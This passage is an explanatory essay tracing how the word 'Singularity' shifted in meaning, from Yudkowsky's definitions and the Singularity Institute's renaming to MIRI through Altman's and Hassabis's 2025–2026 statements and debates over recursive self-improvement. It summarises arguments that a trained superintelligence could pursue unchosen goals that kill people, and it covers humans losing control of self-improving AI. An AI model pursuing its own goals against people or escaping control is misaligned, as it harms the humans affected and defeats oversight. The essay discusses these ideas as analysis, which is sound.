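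Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. Whether each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to more than one further improvement depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapist whatever those facts are, so their escapism is hardly evidence about the algorithms.

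Suppose a reader thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of being possible, and that the idea would attract a quasi-religious following 90% of the time if it were false and 80% of the time if it were true, since people long for transcendence in either case. Learning that the idea has such a following should lower the reader's estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.72), or about 18%. The comparison with religion would matter much more if true ideas rarely attracted that kind of enthusiasm, but people told religious stories about flight for thousands of years before engineers built aeroplanes.

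Geraci wrote that the promises of Apocalyptic AI shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", and he left others to judge their accuracy.

Yudkowsky added that studying people in this way "never works", which is too strong. Most people can't judge an argument about algorithms themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. It matters to them if an expert badly wants the conclusion to be true, or belongs to a group that rewards belief in it. They should then rely less on that expert's confidence, which leaves them about as uncertain as they were before hearing it, but the expert's motives don't give them a reason to believe the opposite. The same caution applies to critics. *Waiting for the Rapture* rejected the idea that some people alive today will live indefinitely "because we all know it's wrong", which also asks readers to accept a conclusion on trust.

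Horgan also complained that the Singularity distracts people from war, inequality and climate change. Yudkowsky accepted that if there were never an intelligence explosion, or if controlling advanced AI proved easy, his institute's work would have been unnecessary, and its money could have bought mosquito nets to prevent malaria. But if he was right about the danger, an AI might later kill the children those nets saved. Critics who call the Singularity a distraction therefore first have to show that the danger is unlikely or that early research would do little to reduce it, and they can't show either by comparing the Singularity to religion.

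## How the word was dropped and came back

Like Horgan, an AI researcher heard the word "Singularity" and assumed that Kurzweil was behind it. A potential supporter of the Singularity Institute had sent the researcher the Institute's short summary of its case and asked if the Institute was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, although the summary never mentioned accelerating change. The story comes from *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, the Institute's 2012 request to LessWrong readers.

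The post blamed Kurzweil's 2005 book. According to the post, "singularity" had meant an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence or an event horizon before the book, and afterwards most people took it to mean accelerating change. This account is slightly oversimplified, since Worley had defined the Singularity in about 2001 as infinitely fast progress, and a 1989 science-fiction story had used the word for overwhelming change. But Kurzweil's book reached far more people than either.

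Readers had similar stories. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name, and another supporter was embarrassed to say the name in full. One commenter warned that correcting people could make things worse, because explaining the different singularities sounded like "internal doctrinal squabbling". Others defended the name, saying that it attracted people comfortable with strange ideas and that the academic might have dismissed the Institute anyway on learning what it believed. These were all anecdotes, and nobody knew how many supporters the name had driven away or attracted.

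### The sale of the name

The post said the Institute would almost certainly not change its name within a year. In December 2012 the Institute agreed to change it as part of a sale. Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, the Institute's brand and the address singularity.org. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). After twelve years spent largely building a movement, the Institute planned to put much more of its budget into research.

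The Institute, which defined "Singularity" most narrowly, had sold the word to one of the organisations that used it most loosely. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, said in the announcement that the word's meaning had "broadened" since 2000. The buyer planned to broaden the Summit too, with sessions on energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. Some people around the university already called it "Singularity" for short.

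On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave the agreement with the university as the immediate reason and said the choice of name was based on market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also advised a general name, because an organisation's work can change. The announcement did not mention that some people found the old name ridiculous, which the post had discussed.

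MIRI said its mission was still to make sure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Yudkowsky had defined the Singularity in almost exactly those words in 2000, so the Institute had dropped the word but kept its definition.

Yudkowsky was blunter on his own website. He wrote that the term once had a much narrower meaning and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". "So forget the word," he told readers, "here's the issue". He then gave his old definition without the word, followed by Good's intelligence explosion.

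### What the replacements kept and lost

No single term replaced "Singularity". Writers chose among several, each of which covers part of the old idea.

| Term | What it kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | The feedback loop | A smarter mind that never improves itself, and the limit on prediction |
| Superintelligence | A mind beyond the human level | The feedback loop, and minds only slightly smarter than people |
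| AI takeoff | The speed of the change | The cause of the change |
| Recursive self-improvement | The feedback loop | How far it goes |

"Intelligence explosion" is the most informative of these, but it suggests a sudden change. Davidson and colleagues use it for all three of their feedback loops, although they think the delays in each make an extremely sudden change unlikely.

"Superintelligence", which Bostrom used as the title of a 2014 book, refers to a result, however it is reached, so the word suits people who worry about very capable machines but doubt the feedback argument. It also sets a higher threshold, since few people would call a mind slightly smarter than the best human a superintelligence, though such a mind would have counted as the Singularity in 2000.

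"Takeoff" has caused the most confusion. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, defines a hard takeoff as a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, with or without recursive self-improvement. ("FOOM", which imitates the sound of something expanding instantly, means roughly the same.) The opposite is a soft takeoff, but people also distinguish fast from slow and continuous from discontinuous. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth, which would eventually outrun any exponential. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes Hanson's version as slow in another sense, because no single project gets far ahead.

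AISafety.info also says that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the term is "no longer in much use" among researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend. It defines the singularity as a future time when AI or other technologies progress extremely fast and radically change the world. That is close to Kurzweil's meaning, which the Institute had wanted to get away from.

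### *The Gentle Singularity*

The word returned to the news in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay titled *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Event horizon" was Yudkowsky's name for the prediction limit, and "takeoff" was one of the terms that had replaced "Singularity".

By the Singularity Institute's definition, the Singularity had not happened. Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building" superintelligence and that existing systems were smarter than people "in many ways". He also called ChatGPT more powerful, in some sense, than any human who has ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it, which does not require greater-than-human intelligence.

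The essay doesn't fit the strong prediction limit either, because it makes many predictions. Altman expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The forecast for 2026 was good. By August, OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to InternetUA's *Технологічна сингулярність вже поруч* (2026). But Altman also wrote that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, which is the weak version of Vinge's claim.

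His "event horizon" is closer to the physicist's than to Vinge's. He found the approach of superintelligence "much less weird" than it should be, just as an astronaut would barely notice crossing the horizon of a large black hole. But the astronaut can't turn back and soon dies, so the comparison suits a warning better than an essay about a gentle change.

Accelerating change fits Altman's account best. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. This is true of any exponential. If something doubles every year, the increase over the next ten years is 1,024 times the increase over the last ten, whatever year it is now, so the curve gives no grounds for saying that people passed a horizon in 2025 and not in 1975. Altman also left out the "rupture" in human history that made Kurzweil's Singularity an event, and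 instead expected wonders to "become routine, and then table stakes".

On the intelligence explosion, Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and admitted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He observed that progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, a speedup of 10 or 120 times, but he gave no reason to think the larval version would develop into the full one. He also described other loops, such as robots that build more robots. He ended by hoping that people would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", though smooth exponential growth (p = 1) falls short of an explosion.

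So the essay fits the modest claim about accelerating change and the weak claim about prediction, and says the other two events are still to come. Readers could easily have thought it claimed more. Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, which made Altman's opening sound like an announcement that this had happened.

### Laboratory leaders in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed the company's main product event in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Afterwards he told Semafor that he understood the word to mean "the era that we're in". By that definition, the claim that the Singularity has arrived could never be wrong. The definition also fits poorly with his metaphor, since foothills come before the mountain. In June, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people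 would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. The Extropians' point of fastest progress can likewise be identified only afterwards.

That May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put "a singularity story" in the title of an issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He was more specific than Hassabis, writing that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor, which would start recursive self-improvement and transform the economy. This is Good's argument, and Clark presented the self-improvement as something that had not yet happened.

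Altman went further in July. A few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. In an interview released on 6 December, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", although eighteen months earlier he had placed humanity past the event horizon.

Journalists had to tell their readers what he meant, and they chose different definitions:

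| Report | Altman's remark | What the report took "singularity" to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* | July | AI surpasses humans |
| ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) | July | AI can improve itself, which brings rapid progress |
| Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* | December | AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it |

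These are roughly the smarter-than-human definition, the intelligence explosion and accelerating change. The first two reports were based on the same podcast but gave different accounts of what had happened.

ABC News' version was the most newsworthy but probably wrong. The sentences it quotes from Altman don't mention self-improvement. In December he described full recursive self-improvement as still to come, and said he did not have high confidence that it would go well for people. InternetUA, relaying a report by the news site Axios, wrote in August that people still set the goals of AI research, checked the results and ran the equipment.

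Quiroz-Gutierrez also attributed to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. The unpredictability is Vinge's idea, and Kurzweil had for decades made predictions with dates and quantities. The sceptic in the same article, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, said that a singularity would require people to lose control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and that OpenAI had been able to shut its models down. None of the early definitions requires a loss of control. The Singularity Institute had hoped to bring about a Singularity in which the AI stayed benevolent.

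By the early definitions, Altman's July remark is true only if "singularity" means a period of unusually fast change. The models' abilities were too uneven to call them simply smarter than people, and the feedback loop still depended on human researchers.

### Explaining the idea without the word

Other writers explained the same ideas in 2025 and 2026 while using the word "Singularity" little or not at all. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and at steering events towards a goal. Defining intelligence by prediction and steering avoids suggesting a chess champion with no social skills, an image that had been a problem for Yudkowsky's earlier readers.

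The book mainly argues that because companies train an AI rather than write its goals line by line, it may end up with goals that nobody chose. Natural selection similarly shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception. If such an AI became far more capable than humanity, it would pursue its own goals and people would die as a side effect. The feedback loop makes this outcome more likely to come quickly, but the argument does not depend on it. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough jumps in capability before self-improvement matters. This makes the case shorter, and a reader can follow it without deciding whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

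James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, used Good's term in the title of *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* (2025). The title and subtitle describe different events. A machine could outperform people at everything without setting off an intelligence explosion. One that was superb at AI research could also start an explosion while still being poor at simple tasks such as counting objects.

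Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had a much broader audience. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), he warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Anyone can follow this warning without a theory of intelligence, but it leaves out the acceleration. A program could improve itself slowly without human direction, and a listener might wonder why that would be an emergency.

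The fullest plain account came from a company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the progression in stages. At first people wrote all the code, then they copied short pieces from chatbots, then AI agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and work for hours alone. The last stage, dated "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when a model could build and train its successor. The account presents each stage as a small extension of the one before, as Yudkowsky had recommended in his essay on inferential distance.

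Anthropic also raised the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this may matter most. It replied that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements and little from flashes of genius, so automating the routine work would still make progress compound. This is a reasonable answer, but it comes from a company describing its own product, and compounding is not enough for an explosion if each gain gets harder to find. Anthropic allowed for this in one of its possible futures, in which the curves flatten, though it thought this unlikely.

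*Time* put immortality on its cover in 2011. Fifteen years later, the magazine published *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), with a headline that described the feedback loop. Booth introduced readers to recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, and asked whether to believe the people who fear that progress will "accelerate violently".

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

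While these writers were using "superintelligence" for minds far beyond the human level, the American government gave it another meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new name therefore covers everything the law already counted as AI, including many modest programs that make predictions or recommendations.

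"Singularity" lost its meaning gradually, as novelists, inventors, conference organisers and journalists each used it for something slightly different. The order was intended to do the same to "superintelligence", and did so in a day. The space and capital letters distinguish the official term from the older one in print, but not in speech. For example, an official who says an agency has adopted super intelligence may mean that it has bought software for sorting applications.

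The damage is limited so far because the order binds only federal agencies. In November, Croxton still used "superintelligent AI" in the old sense in a publication for people who work in government technology, and described how faster research might create a "runaway loop". But those readers now have to work out from context which sense a document uses. A warning about superintelligence is also easier to dismiss when the word covers tools people already use at work.

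### Did a new name help?

Dropping "Singularity" solved the problem that had worried the Institute. A researcher who reads a paper on the intelligence explosion today is unlikely to reply with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. In September 2026 a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on the subject. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) summarises it in a few hundred words, covering the mechanism, the evidence from inside the companies and a scenario in which a year's advances take weeks. It also lists what could prevent this, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs, all of which Yudkowsky's five-minute talk had left out.

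The new vocabulary is probably only part of the reason people came to take the idea more seriously. In 2007 Yudkowsky had to ask listeners to imagine a machine that helped to design its successor, and by 2026 Anthropic could describe one at work. The head of Google DeepMind also used "singularity" to close a product launch, which he could hardly have done if the word itself had made the idea sound crazy. He told Semafor that the company had "debated it back and forth" first, so the word still carried some risk, but people seem to have objected mostly to the forecast, which looked absurd at the time.

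Writers have also begun to use the newer terms in different ways. For Anthropic, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Der Spiegel (2026) describes improvement in a loop and adds that the AI could set its own goals. Olson's definition includes speed, and Stanciuc's requires only that AI build better versions of itself. An AI that took ten years to design each successor would satisfy Anthropic's definition but not Olson's. When OpenAI published material on the subject, the programmer Willison (2026) remarked that "RSI" seemed to be the company's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another goal whose meaning people dispute.

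Vague terms did little harm while the subject was confined to mailing lists and magazine covers, but they matter more now that people want rules. Altman said in December that laboratories would need common limits on how fast AI improves itself, and such a limit requires an agreed way to measure the speed. Burnham's warning has a similar gap. In one possible future Anthropic describes, AI does nearly all the research while a few people choose the directions and judge the results. Progress could then be many times faster than today, yet the company could truthfully say that its AI was not improving itself without human direction.
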